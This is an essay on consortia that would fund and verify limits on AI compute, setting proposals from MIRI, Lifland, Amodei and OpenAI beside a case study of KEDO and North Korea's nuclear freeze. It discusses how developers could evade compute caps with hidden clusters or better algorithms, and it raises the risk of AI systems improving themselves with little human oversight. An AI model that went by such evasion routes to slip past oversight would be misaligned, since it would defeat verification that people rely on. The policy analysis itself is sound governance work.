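# Third-party consortia for financing and administering verified limits on AI compute

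## Limits on AI compute and what a consortium would do

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Several researchers, and lately the heads of some AI companies, want to slow the development of the most capable ("frontier") systems so that safety work can catch up, and they usually propose doing this by restricting compute. A company or state that accepts such a restriction gives up money and competitive position, and its rivals gain little from its promise unless someone can check it. One possible answer is a consortium, an independent body that several interested parties would set up and finance to pay for a limit, check it and administer it. Its contributors, the parties that put in money, could be governments, companies or donors. The restrained parties, the companies or states that accept the limit, might also contribute. Governments created a body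 of this kind in 1995, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to pay for North Korea's nuclear freeze. The AI proposals described below cover some of what such a body would do.

### Compute, FLOP and training runs

A current AI model is a collection of numbers called weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the count at hundreds of billions to trillions. Software sets the weights during a training run. It shows the model a piece of text, measures how badly the model predicts what comes next, shifts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The first and largest stage of training is called pretraining.

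Training a model consists of additions and multiplications. Each is called a FLOP (a floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOP measures the size of the run. A common rule of thumb estimates this total by multiplying the number of weights by the number of text fragments ("tokens") in the training data, and then by six. A model with 100 billion weights and 1.7 trillion tokens of data therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹², or roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. An inspector can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the hours they ran. If the two figures differ greatly, the account of the run is incomplete.

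Besides training models, an AI company uses chips to run finished models for its customers (inference), run thousands of smaller experiments to find better methods, and do safety research, often in the same data centres.

Compute is an attractive target for limits because the other ingredients of AI progress are hard to control. An algorithm fits in a short file, and a researcher can memorise it and take it to another company, but chips are physical objects that can be counted. Scher and colleagues argue for verification on the grounds that AI chips are expensive and specialised, that frontier development needs thousands of them, and that few firms make them, so new ones can be tracked from the factory.

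Compute is an imperfect target for limits because it is an input, and better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend held, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP three years from now would match a run 27 times as large today. Progress can also come suddenly: by the same estimate, the transformer architecture that underlies today's language models cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Some recent gains also come from letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, which a limit on training does not restrict. So a compute limit needs someone with the authority to keep revising it.

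### What a limit can restrict

The simplest limit is a fixed cap on the number of FLOP a developer may use in a single training run. Scher and colleagues included such a cap in the agreement they drafted in November 2025 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The cap lets a company use its remaining chips as it likes, subject to any other rules.

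A cap on the share of compute that goes into capabilities research covers small experiments as well as large training runs. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives the example of a 10% cap on compute for AI research and development in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026). A company under this cap could use the rest of its chips to keep selling access to its existing models, so it would keep its current revenue but lose some of its future products. The cap is difficult to apply because someone has to decide which of a company's workloads count as research, and someone else has to be able to check.

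Another limit is a waiting period, which bars a company from using a new model to build the next one for some weeks or months after finishing it. The rule is meant to address recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with less and less human involvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Such a rule does not specify a number of FLOP, but Lifland argues that checking it requires the same records as checking a compute cap. The company has to show that none of its internal machines is running the restricted model, and that the copies it serves to customers are not doing research that gets back to the company.

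The last kind of limit is a register of chips, or a cap on how many a party may hold without supervision. The MIRI draft includes both. Coalition governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and allow large groups of chips only in monitored facilities.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The draft is the most complete and most severe text of the group. Its purpose is to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks.

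Scher and colleagues propose two thresholds for training. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", is prohibited. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and trains under its monitoring. Training below 10²² FLOP requires neither. Some existing models exceed the Strict Threshold. The paper lists DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴, so nobody could repeat either run under these rules. Scher and colleagues say they chose low numbers because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they describe the numbers as guesses that negotiators could change.

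Alongside these thresholds, no one may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that policy papers use as a unit, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A rough calculation suggests why 16 might be a sensible number. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated 16-bit speed. If a training run gets half of that, 16 chips deliver 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. A hidden cluster of that size would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, but would need about four years to reach the ban threshold of 10²⁴.

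That reassurance does not last if algorithms keep improving. To hold capability constant, the permitted cluster would have to shrink threefold each year along with the FLOP requirement, going from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. At some point after that, as Scher and colleagues write, ordinary consumer computers become the problem. For this reason, their draft includes a ban on research that advances general AI capabilities, which is its most contentious provision and one they say they dislike. The ban would also change what a checking body has to do, since interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers takes different skills from counting chips.

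They acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist and propose working toward it in stages, starting with transparency measures. The agreement is useful here as a worked example of how much a compute limit has to cover once its designers take evasion seriously.

### Conditional and unconditional pacing

Lifland uses "pacing" for any deliberate step that delays when AI systems reach a given level of capability. He sorts pacing proposals by whether the slowdown is conditional, which safeguards they require, which research inputs they restrict, and what someone must verify.

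Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout. For example, a 10% research cap stays at 10% whatever the models turn out to do. Conditional pacing applies the restriction only when some condition is met, such as a model passing a capability threshold or failing a risk assessment. One company might have to slow down while another does not, or the same company might be restricted one week and not the next. Lifland treats this as a spectrum, with "quasi-conditional" pacing in the middle, where somebody adjusts the restriction by judgement as events unfold instead of using preset triggers.

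The distinction matters to a body that handles money because a contributor to an unconditional limit can know in advance what it is buying, and an auditor can check whether the restrained party complied by comparing two numbers. Under a conditional limit, any payment or penalty depends on an evaluator's opinion of whether a model is dangerous, which the restrained party has a strong incentive to contest. However, an unconditional cap restrains harmless work as well as dangerous work, and the restrained party will want compensation for both.

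Conditional rules still require control over compute. Lifland considers a rule that says only that developers must monitor their models properly. A company that failed to do so would presumably have to stop some of its training until it complied, and someone would have to confirm that it was not continuing that training in any of its data centres. He concludes that nearly every pacing proposal short of switching the chips off needs what he calls verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular company reports of what the compute was used for, checked by an outside auditor. He has medium confidence in the argument.

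Lifland also argues that if a rule holds up training runs but lets research continue, researchers will accumulate better methods that they cannot yet use at full scale, which he calls a "software overhang". When training resumes, capability may rise in a sudden burst, which is roughly what the delay was supposed to prevent. In the meantime, the unused methods can leak to other companies, or China can steal them. If research continued at the threefold yearly trend during a one-year freeze on large runs, the first new run would perform as if it had three times its actual compute. After a six-week freeze, the gain would be about 13%. The trend is historical, and AI systems that help with the research may well be making it steeper. Lifland therefore prefers limits on research compute to limits on training runs alone. The argument seems sound, but it assumes that much of what researchers find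 in small experiments works at large scale.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on safety work. He asked companies to give outside evaluators employee-level access. He also asked democratic governments and companies to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and the United States to seek coordination with China. He noted that some of the coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support.

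On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these restricts compute. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

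Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, outlines a US law with five elements: risk assessments, mandatory testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. The speed limit is the wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, with an exception for safety work. For pacing, the law could either cap compute or let an agency block the training or deployment of any model that passes a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety and security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports that Amodei prefers blocking to compute caps. He names CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, as a candidate for the job, and proposes no values for the thresholds.

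In Lifland's terms this is a choice for conditional pacing, and people who want slower development disagree about it. A capability threshold stays relevant as algorithms improve, and it doesn't restrict safe models. But it works only if the agency can tell what a model is capable of. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes an essay by Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, who argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably do so, and that companies might continue dangerous development with official approval. The MIRI draft is based on the same doubt, and is meant to stop development before anyone has trained a dangerous model, when there is nothing yet to test. A FLOP count is a crude proxy, but a developer can state it before the run begins, which is a considerable advantage for a consortium that has to release or withhold money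 based on the result.

Anthropic has also voluntarily postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company is also trying out a rule to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on the capabilities of future models. Amodei concedes that this is far less than he wants the law to require. Diario TI notes that both measures are experiments, not permanent commitments.

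Amodei says the gap between American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead. It is unclear how much the delay slows Anthropic, because its smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Lifland warns about this pattern, which Anthropic has partly offset by moving dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow.

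A few hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. Altman and Brockman want evolving limits on how smart AI systems become relative to people, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, developers would have to show that humans can still monitor the model. The statement proposes no limit on compute and does not mention Amodei.

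For the thresholds they favour perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over all the tokens in a test text, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, one of them correct, scores 10, and a better model scores lower. Perplexity is continuous and takes little compute to calculate, which makes it appealing as a common measure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports serious reservations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Third parties cannot verify the figures that OpenAI has published, because they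 come from its internal code. The statement also does not settle who would enforce the limits.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company that says it has postponed a training run did so deliberately or was behind schedule anyway. Asked by an interviewer on 18 November whether Anthropic's approach was safe, Altman answered "I don't know" and, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*, added that Anthropic does not really know what OpenAI is doing either. When OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, rivals had to take that on trust. Embedded evaluators might eventually be able to vouch for such claims. Amodei himself writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in his review of the essay in his newsletter, thezvi.

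Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that AI can be built safely. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would still object if every relevant party paused together. A consortium that included the competitors and verified their restraint would address the first reason but not the other two. A developer who holds those two might accept a slower pace but would not agree to stop entirely for any realistic payment.

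### Four jobs

A consortium would have to raise money from its contributors, check that restrained parties stay within the limit, and pay for restraint where the agreement includes payment. It would also have to set the limit, decide when it changes, and determine whether someone has broken it.

Existing proposals are most useful on verification. Lifland wants third-party auditors, ideally with government backing. Amodei wants embedded evaluators, who could come from government or licensed private organisations. The MIRI draft proposes inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. It also includes a role for member states' intelligence services, on the assumption that the United States and China will each want to check compliance themselves.

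The proposals also cover who should decide, but they differ. The MIRI draft gives the power to an executive council of governments, kept small so that it can change the rules quickly. Amodei gives it to a national agency. Altman and Brockman write that society must determine how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name a body to do this. None of them proposes giving contributors board seats in return for funding.

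Payment gets much less attention. Scher and colleagues suggest that reluctant states could receive security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, with sanctions as a fallback. These benefits would be payments in kind between governments. None of the mechanisms described so far compensates companies. Under a cap, a waiting period or an agency with the power to block, the company that slows down bears the cost, and adding an auditor or an embedded evaluator doesn't change that.

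It is unclear how much a delay costs a company. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but give no figure. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. One day's trading is weak evidence, since the price may have moved for other reasons and investors may have liked the essay more than they minded the six-week delay. Still, it is a reason not to assume that every delay needs a subsidy. Longer and stricter limits would presumably need subsidies, which could become very large. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market debut in November, so a contributor would need a great deal of money to change such a company's plans with funding alone.

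The mechanisms above are weakest at raising that money. A state can fund inspectors from taxes, and a regulator can charge the companies it supervises, but neither arrangement pools money from governments, companies and donors to support a limit they all want.

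## KEDO, the consortium that paid for North Korea's nuclear freeze

The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) pooled money for a limit that all its contributors wanted, a freeze on North Korea's nuclear programme. Japan, South Korea and the United States founded it in March 1995 to deliver what the United States had promised North Korea in return for the freeze. KEDO shipped oil to North Korea for about seven years and began building two nuclear reactors there. It abandoned the reactors in 2006, after spending about a third of their budget.

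### The 1994 bargain

North Korea joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1985. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In 1992 North Korea declared its material to the IAEA, which found discrepancies in the declaration. The next year, North Korea threatened to leave the treaty. In the spring of 1994 it began unloading spent fuel from its working reactor, possibly to extract plutonium for weapons. *The Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* (Wit, 1999) credits a visit by former US president Jimmy Carter with helping to avoid further escalation and opening the way to talks. Joel Wit coordinated the resulting deal at the US State Department, so he knew it in detail but also had a stake in its survival.

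The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite-moderated reactors and the plant for extracting plutonium from their fuel. According to KEDO, the freeze covered a working experimental reactor of 5 MWe (megawatts of electrical output), a 50 MWe reactor under construction and a partly built reprocessing plant, all at Yongbyon, and a 200 MWe reactor under construction at Taechon. The two unfinished reactors would have had 50 times the capacity of the working one, so most of the plutonium production that the freeze prevented would have come from them.

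North Korea was to receive two light-water reactors with a total capacity of about 2,000 MWe by 2003, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on weapons of mass destruction. To make up for the energy it had given up, it would also receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995, and then 500,000 tons a year until the first reactor was finished. The United States also agreed to move towards normal relations. *A Bridge Too Far*, a 2006 retrospective on KEDO, says the agreement was based on both governments' expectation that simultaneous steps would gradually wear away their distrust.

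Light-water reactors suited the United States better than the reactors they would replace. *KEDO* (Aoki, 2017) explains that their waste is harder to divert to weapons, that inspectors can monitor them more easily, and that North Korea would have had to buy the fuel abroad. But they would cost an estimated $4.6 billion, more than the United States would pay alone. Its negotiators therefore wrote the consortium into the deal, which commits the United States to "organize under its leadership an international consortium" to finance and supply the reactors ("The World and Japan" Database, 1994).

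South Korea wanted to provide reactors of its own standard design, and Japan offered to help pay for them. For eight months North Korea resisted relying on the South, but it gave way in June 1995. By then President Clinton had written to North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Il, promising that the United States would supply the reactors and the oil if every other arrangement failed.

### A board of paying members

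KEDO's charter, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1995), gave all authority to an executive board that had one representative from each of the three founders and decided by consensus. States that joined later sat on advisory committees and in a yearly general conference that could only make recommendations. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) got a board seat in 1997 in exchange for about $15 million a year, on the condition that its support remained "substantial and sustained". By 2000 KEDO had 13 members.

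The founders made the organisation easy to join and leave. Each member contributed whatever it thought appropriate, and no member was liable for KEDO's debts. Each member's obligations were subject to its own laws, including its legislature's budget decisions. A member could withdraw on 90 days' notice. The charter also allowed contributions from private sources and listed escrow and letters of credit among the ways to pay.

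In its annual report, KEDO (2002) breaks down the support it had received by the end of 2001:

| Contributor | Support, March 1995 to December 2001 |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $604.5 million |
| United States | $310.9 million |
| Japan | $292.6 million |
| Euratom | $82.1 million |
| 26 other contributors together | $30.8 million |

The four board members thus supplied about 98% of the money. Australia gave $13.3 million, Indonesia sent fuel oil, and Hungary and Poland gave $10,000 each. Wit writes that other governments disliked having no say in decisions, and that they saw the reactors as essentially a South Korean commercial venture and KEDO as an American creation.

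KEDO borrowed most of the South Korean and Japanese money from the two countries' state banks, and owed them $683.5 million at the end of 2001. Its balance sheet listed the unfinished reactors as an asset worth $793.7 million, their cost so far. KEDO could hope to recover that sum only if it completed the reactors and North Korea then paid for them.

The board did not settle how to divide the cost until November 1998, four years after the Agreed Framework. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that South Korea would pay 70% of a $4.6 billion budget, Japan $1 billion, and the European Union 75 million ecu (the forerunner of the euro). The United States promised only to seek money for the oil. The South Korean and Japanese shares left 8% of the reactor budget uncovered. Japan postponed the problem by paying 30% for the first two years. Its share then dropped to 22%,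 and the magazine later reported that the board had to find other contributors to cover the difference.

KEDO had 48 staff at the end of 2001, and board members kept eight people at the reactor site at Kumho on North Korea's east coast. The charter forbade the staff to take instructions from any government. But according to Wit, ministries in each capital reviewed every draft agreement before KEDO's negotiators could show it to North Korea, and often had to approve changes as talks went on. Some of the resulting disputes had little to do with the project. Aoki recounts one delay over whether an environmental report should call the water beside the site the "East Sea" or the "Sea of Japan", which the staff resolved by calling it the "Sea".

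### Oil deliveries and yearly appropriations

The oil was the only thing of economic value that KEDO supplied in quantity, and KEDO was chronically short of money to buy it. The United States had taken responsibility for raising the funds, and in January 1995 Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress to expect an annual cost of $20 to $30 million. According to its accounts, KEDO delivered 559,613 tonnes in 2001 for $90.9 million including freight. At that price, about $162 a tonne, the promised 500,000 tonnes would have cost $81 million.

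KEDO had to supply a fixed quantity of oil at market prices, but its income depended on annual votes by legislatures. Republicans, who mostly opposed the deal, won control of both houses of Congress within weeks of its signing. KEDO borrowed when contributions didn't cover the cost of the oil. By early 1998 its debt was approaching $50 million and deliveries had almost stopped, because it needed all its available and expected funds to repay what it owed. Wit blames the United States for most of this, saying it overestimated what other countries would give, underestimated the cost and contributed too little itself.

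Japan had provided $19 million in 1996 as collateral for bank loans, which helped KEDO pay suppliers while it waited for contributions, but the shortage persisted. KEDO started 2001 with $15.5 million in unpaid oil bills, incurred another $91.4 million, and received $72.6 million that it could spend on oil. It ended the year with $34.4 million in liabilities. During 2001 it took out and repaid $102 million in short-term loans to keep the shipments going.

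Yearly appropriations also let a contributor add conditions. NTI's *Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO)* records that Congress cut the $35 million oil budget in September 1998. North Korea had just fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and US intelligence suspected that it was building an underground nuclear facility. Congress restored the money in October but tied it to progress on several matters, including North Korea's ballistic missiles, which the Agreed Framework did not ban. North Korea threatened to scrap the deal over the late oil deliveries, Congress's stance and the slow reactor work.

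A restrained party that has kept a bargain for four years has reason to object when new terms are added. But a legislature will find it hard to approve money every year for a government that is firing rockets over an ally. KEDO had no reserve large enough to keep these two problems from affecting each other.

### The Supply Agreement

KEDO and North Korea signed the contract for the reactors, the Supply Agreement, on 15 December 1995. USIA's *KEDO, DPRK Conclude Supply Agreement for LWR Project* (1995) carries the full White House fact sheet summarising the agreement. KEDO would design and build both reactors, train the operators and provide the first load of fuel. North Korea would license the plants and run them.

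KEDO would finance all of this, and North Korea would repay it without interest, in cash or goods. According to the fact sheet, repayment for each reactor would take 20 years from its completion, including a three-year grace period, in equal half-yearly instalments. The notes to KEDO's accounts instead give a term of 20 years beginning three years after completion. The fact sheet's version looks right, because Japan lent its share on matching terms. The financing agreement between Japan and KEDO (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *軽水炉プロジェクトの実施のための資金供与に関する日本国政府と朝鮮半島エネルギー開発機構との間の協定*) calls for 34 equal half-yearly instalments, which would cover the 17 years left after the grace period.

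These terms included a large gift even if North Korea paid in full. If the reactors cost $4.6 billion and money earns 5% a year, the 34 instalments would be worth about $2.65 billion on the day of completion, or 58% of the price. The two sides would settle the actual price later, based on the contract costs and the reactors' market value. According to Aoki, some KEDO members thought North Korea would probably never pay. Calling the reactors a loan may still have helped governments defend the deal at home.

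KEDO took on more risk than its borrower. Under the Japanese agreement, KEDO had to start repaying 42 months after completion or 137 months after the contract took effect, whichever came first. The contract took effect in early 2000, so KEDO had to start repaying by mid-2011 even if the reactors were not producing electricity.

The delivery schedule depended on what North Korea did, and the other way round:

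| KEDO's progress | What North Korea had to do |
|---|---|
| Signing of the Supply Agreement | Let the IAEA resume inspections of facilities outside the freeze |
| Throughout construction | Keep the freeze, stay in the NPT and cooperate on storing its spent fuel safely |
| A "significant portion" complete, but no key nuclear components delivered | Come into full compliance with its IAEA inspection agreement |
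| Delivery of key nuclear components for the first reactor begins | Start sending its spent fuel abroad |
| First reactor complete | Begin dismantling the frozen facilities |
| Second reactor complete | Finish dismantling them |

Full compliance was the main hurdle. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea would have to take "all steps that may be deemed necessary by the IAEA" to verify its original declaration (NTI, 2021) and explain the discrepancies that had started the crisis. By putting off full compliance, the negotiators got an immediate freeze and avoided an argument about the past that might have prevented any deal. They also withheld the parts that make a reactor work until the IAEA was satisfied.

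The drawback was that KEDO would have to spend heavily before reaching that point, and it could not recover money spent on excavating the site. North Korea could still reverse everything it had done, for example by restarting a shut reactor. The penalties mentioned in the fact sheet apply to late or missed payments, which the two sides covered in a separate 1997 protocol. If North Korea broke the freeze, KEDO's practical remedy was to stop deliveries.

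### Payment and inspection in separate hands

The IAEA monitored the freeze from November 1994, before KEDO existed, until December 2002. KEDO had no inspectors at Yongbyon. Its charter made its work "subject to" North Korea's compliance and provided that KEDO "may take appropriate steps" if North Korea did not comply. The charter did not set a test for compliance or oblige the board to accept the IAEA's judgement. In effect, the contributors decided whether to keep paying once the inspectors had supplied the facts.

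This division protected the inspections from KEDO's money troubles. When KEDO's oil deliveries nearly stopped in 1998, the IAEA's inspectors remained at Yongbyon because KEDO did not pay them. The division also meant that nobody who gained from building the reactors had to certify that North Korea deserved them. But KEDO would bear the cost of any slow inspection, while the IAEA had no budgetary reason to hurry. Wit expected construction to pause in about 2002 while the IAEA examined North Korea's nuclear past. He thought the examination could take two years even with full cooperation, based on the IAEA's check of South Africa's dismantled weapons programme in the early 1990s. KEDO would have had to send its crews home and slow component manufacturing, at a cost of millions of dollars.

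The IAEA and KEDO also left a gap between them. IAEA inspectors could confirm that the listed facilities were idle, but the 1998 suspicion about an underground site came from US intelligence and reached KEDO when Congress threatened its oil budget. KEDO had no procedure of its own for investigating such a claim.

KEDO checked whether North Korea was using the oil only for heating and electricity, as it had agreed. It installed flow meters at seven power plants and took data from the control room of a smaller eighth plant. North Korea submitted the daily readings every two weeks. Coal dust, extreme temperatures and an unstable electricity supply damaged the equipment, and in 2001 the meters measured a smaller share of the oil than KEDO considered acceptable. When equipment failed, KEDO provisionally accepted North Korea's own figures if they fitted the plant's capacity and history. This let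 deliveries continue, but KEDO could check only whether the figures for those periods were plausible.

KEDO's *Nuclear Safety* explains that KEDO also arranged the safety reviews of the reactors and that the IAEA took part in them. These reviews examined whether the plants would be safe to run and were separate from the monitoring of the freeze.

### Why the reactors were late

The target date for the reactors was 2003. KEDO poured the first concrete for the main buildings in August 2002.

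Politics caused some of the delay. In September 1996 a North Korean submarine landed crew members in the South, and KEDO's dealings with the North gradually stopped until North Korea expressed regret. Work on the site began in August 1997. A year later the rocket launch led Japan to suspend its $1 billion contribution, which it restored only after pressure from the United States and South Korea. Meanwhile, the dispute over cost shares continued. KEDO signed the main construction contract with the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), a South Korean utility, in December 1999. According to KEDO, the contract took effect in February 2000, once it had concluded its loan agreements with the two state banks.

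Other delays came from building anything so large in North Korea. In April 2000 North Korea withdrew about half of its 185 workers in a dispute over pay, and KEPCO brought in some 430 replacements from Uzbekistan, a KEDO member. This cost more than the raise would have, but Aoki reports that some at KEDO thought it worth the money to show that KEDO would not give in to unreasonable demands. The American company expected to supply the turbine generators declined to take part, so KEDO had to turn to a Japanese consortium. Suppliers worried about who would pay for a nuclear accident in a country without a working liability system.

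The parties had also made no provision for upgrading North Korea's electricity grid, which could not carry the output of even one of the new reactors. GAO, the US General Accounting Office, put the cost of the upgrade at up to $750 million and warned that nobody was obliged to pay. Aoki later put it at over $1 billion. Without the upgrade, KEDO could have met its contract by building the reactors and North Korea would still not have received the electricity.

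### The end of the oil and the reactors

In autumn 2002 the United States said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. Enrichment is a route to a bomb that, unlike plutonium production, needs no reactor, so the programme could go ahead while the Yongbyon reactor stood idle. It still violated the Agreed Framework, which committed North Korea to a 1991 declaration with the South that rules out enrichment.

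The United States wanted to stop the oil deliveries, but Japan and South Korea said on 11 November that they intended to continue with the project. Three days later the board condemned the enrichment programme and suspended the deliveries from December. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of that month, announced on 10 January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and then restarted the Yongbyon reactor. The oil was the only benefit KEDO could cut off quickly, and the freeze ended within weeks of the suspension.

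Reactor construction continued for another year because the board needed consensus to stop it, and South Korea feared that stopping would harden the North's position. In November 2003 the board agreed to suspend the work for a year from 1 December, and in 2004 it extended the suspension. North Korea declared in February 2005 that it had made nuclear weapons. The last KEDO staff left the site on 8 January 2006, and North Korea refused to let them take about $44.5 million worth of equipment. The board terminated the project on 31 May 2006, citing North Korea's "continued and extended failure" to take the steps that the Supply Agreement required.

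According to NTI, the project had by then cost $1.56 billion, of which South Korea had contributed $1.13 billion. That 72% was close to its agreed share of the full budget. KEDO demanded compensation from North Korea and still exists on paper to settle its remaining obligations. In December 2006, KEPCO agreed to pay for winding up the project in exchange for KEDO's physical assets outside North Korea, which included reactor parts that manufacturers had already begun to make. The South Korean and Japanese governments had lent most of the project's money through their own banks. They had few ways to recover it, because KEDO had hardly any other income and its charter made no member liable for its debts.

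### Whether the freeze was worth paying for

Supporters of the deal can point to eight years in which North Korea produced no plutonium at Yongbyon and did no work on two reactors with 50 times the capacity of the one it had. The $1.56 billion that KEDO's contributors lost on the reactors comes to about $195 million for each of those years, and the oil added up to about $90 million a year. This seems cheap if the alternative was a much larger stock of plutonium or the war that many feared in 1994. But nobody knows whether North Korea could have finished the larger reactors, and Aoki acknowledges that the gains were reversed once the project ended.

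Critics reply that North Korea took the oil while working towards a bomb by another route, which would mean the contributors paid only for a change of method. exl.pages.dev's *Agreed Framework* puts the start of the enrichment programme in the mid- or late 1990s, when the freeze was only a few years old and George W. Bush, who doubted the deal, was not yet president. The page is a copy of a Wikipedia article, so it is a weak source for a disputed date. A Hoover Institution essay of about 1997 also described serious problems with giving North Korea large reactors, both in principle and because of the proliferation risk, but acknowledged that there were few peaceful ways to stop the plutonium production.

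Both sides accept that the frozen facilities stayed shut, but they disagree about what North Korea intended. In January 1999, before the enrichment programme was known, Wit described two possibilities. North Korea might have been buying time from the beginning. Alternatively, it might have wanted better relations while keeping a weapons option in case the United States did not deliver, and relied more on that option as the oil deliveries and reactor construction fell behind. The enrichment programme is consistent with either account.

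The late oil is weaker evidence for the second account than it first appears, at least for the final years. North Korea had about 296,000 tonnes in storage at the end of 2001, nearly all it had room for, so it was not running short by then. It had the most reason to feel cheated over the reactors and normal relations. The freeze seems to have succeeded on plutonium at the listed sites, but there is little sign that it changed North Korea's wish to have a bomb. Better funding would have removed one of North Korea's grievances but would not have revealed an enrichment plant.

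### What carries over to compute

Like KEDO, a consortium for compute limits would have to meet fixed commitments with funding approved one year at a time. If it guaranteed continuous inspection or a set amount of compensation but relied on voluntary contributions, a single hostile legislature could put it in default by withholding funds. The risk would be greatest just after a dispute with the restrained party, when the payments matter most.

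Separating the payer from the inspector seems worth copying, with a clearer rule for how an inspector's finding leads to a payment or a suspension. Lifland's audited reports of compute use would rely on equipment inside the restrained party's own facilities, much as KEDO relied on its flow meters. An auditor would need to decide in advance how long to accept the party's own numbers when the equipment fails.

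Undeclared sites would be a problem for compute limits too, possibly a worse one. North Korea needed a hidden industrial plant to get around the freeze, while a developer might need only a modest hidden cluster or better algorithms.

Other parts of the KEDO case do not apply to compute limits. KEDO restrained only North Korea, and its contributors did not have to shut down reactors of their own. A compute limit would have to bind several competitors at once, some of whom might also be paying for it. If one of them left, the others would have a reason to leave too, to avoid falling behind. Japan and South Korea did not face that pressure when North Korea restarted its reactor, because they were not competing with it in the same market.

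Inspectors at Yongbyon also had the simple task of checking whether certain machines at a fixed site were off. Most compute limits would instead restrict what running chips do, and moving a forbidden workload to another data centre is far easier than moving a reactor.

KEDO could also offer a fairly close substitute for what North Korea gave up. The frozen reactors had a planned capacity of 255 MWe, and KEDO offered about 2,000 MWe in their place. A compute consortium would have no obvious equivalent to offer a company that sells access to the most capable models. A state without a frontier developer might accept computing capacity for approved uses, as the MIRI draft suggests. A frontier company would probably want money, and Anthropic's stock market debut alone raised more than 17 times KEDO's entire reactor budget.

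The pace of technical change may be the hardest difference between KEDO and a compute consortium to overcome. KEDO's members took more than five years to get from the Agreed Framework to a construction contract, but the freeze was already in place, and methods of producing plutonium changed little while they argued over cost shares. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, a FLOP cap that was suitable at the start of a five-year negotiation would be about 240 times too loose by the end.

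## Funds that paid for restraint in other fields

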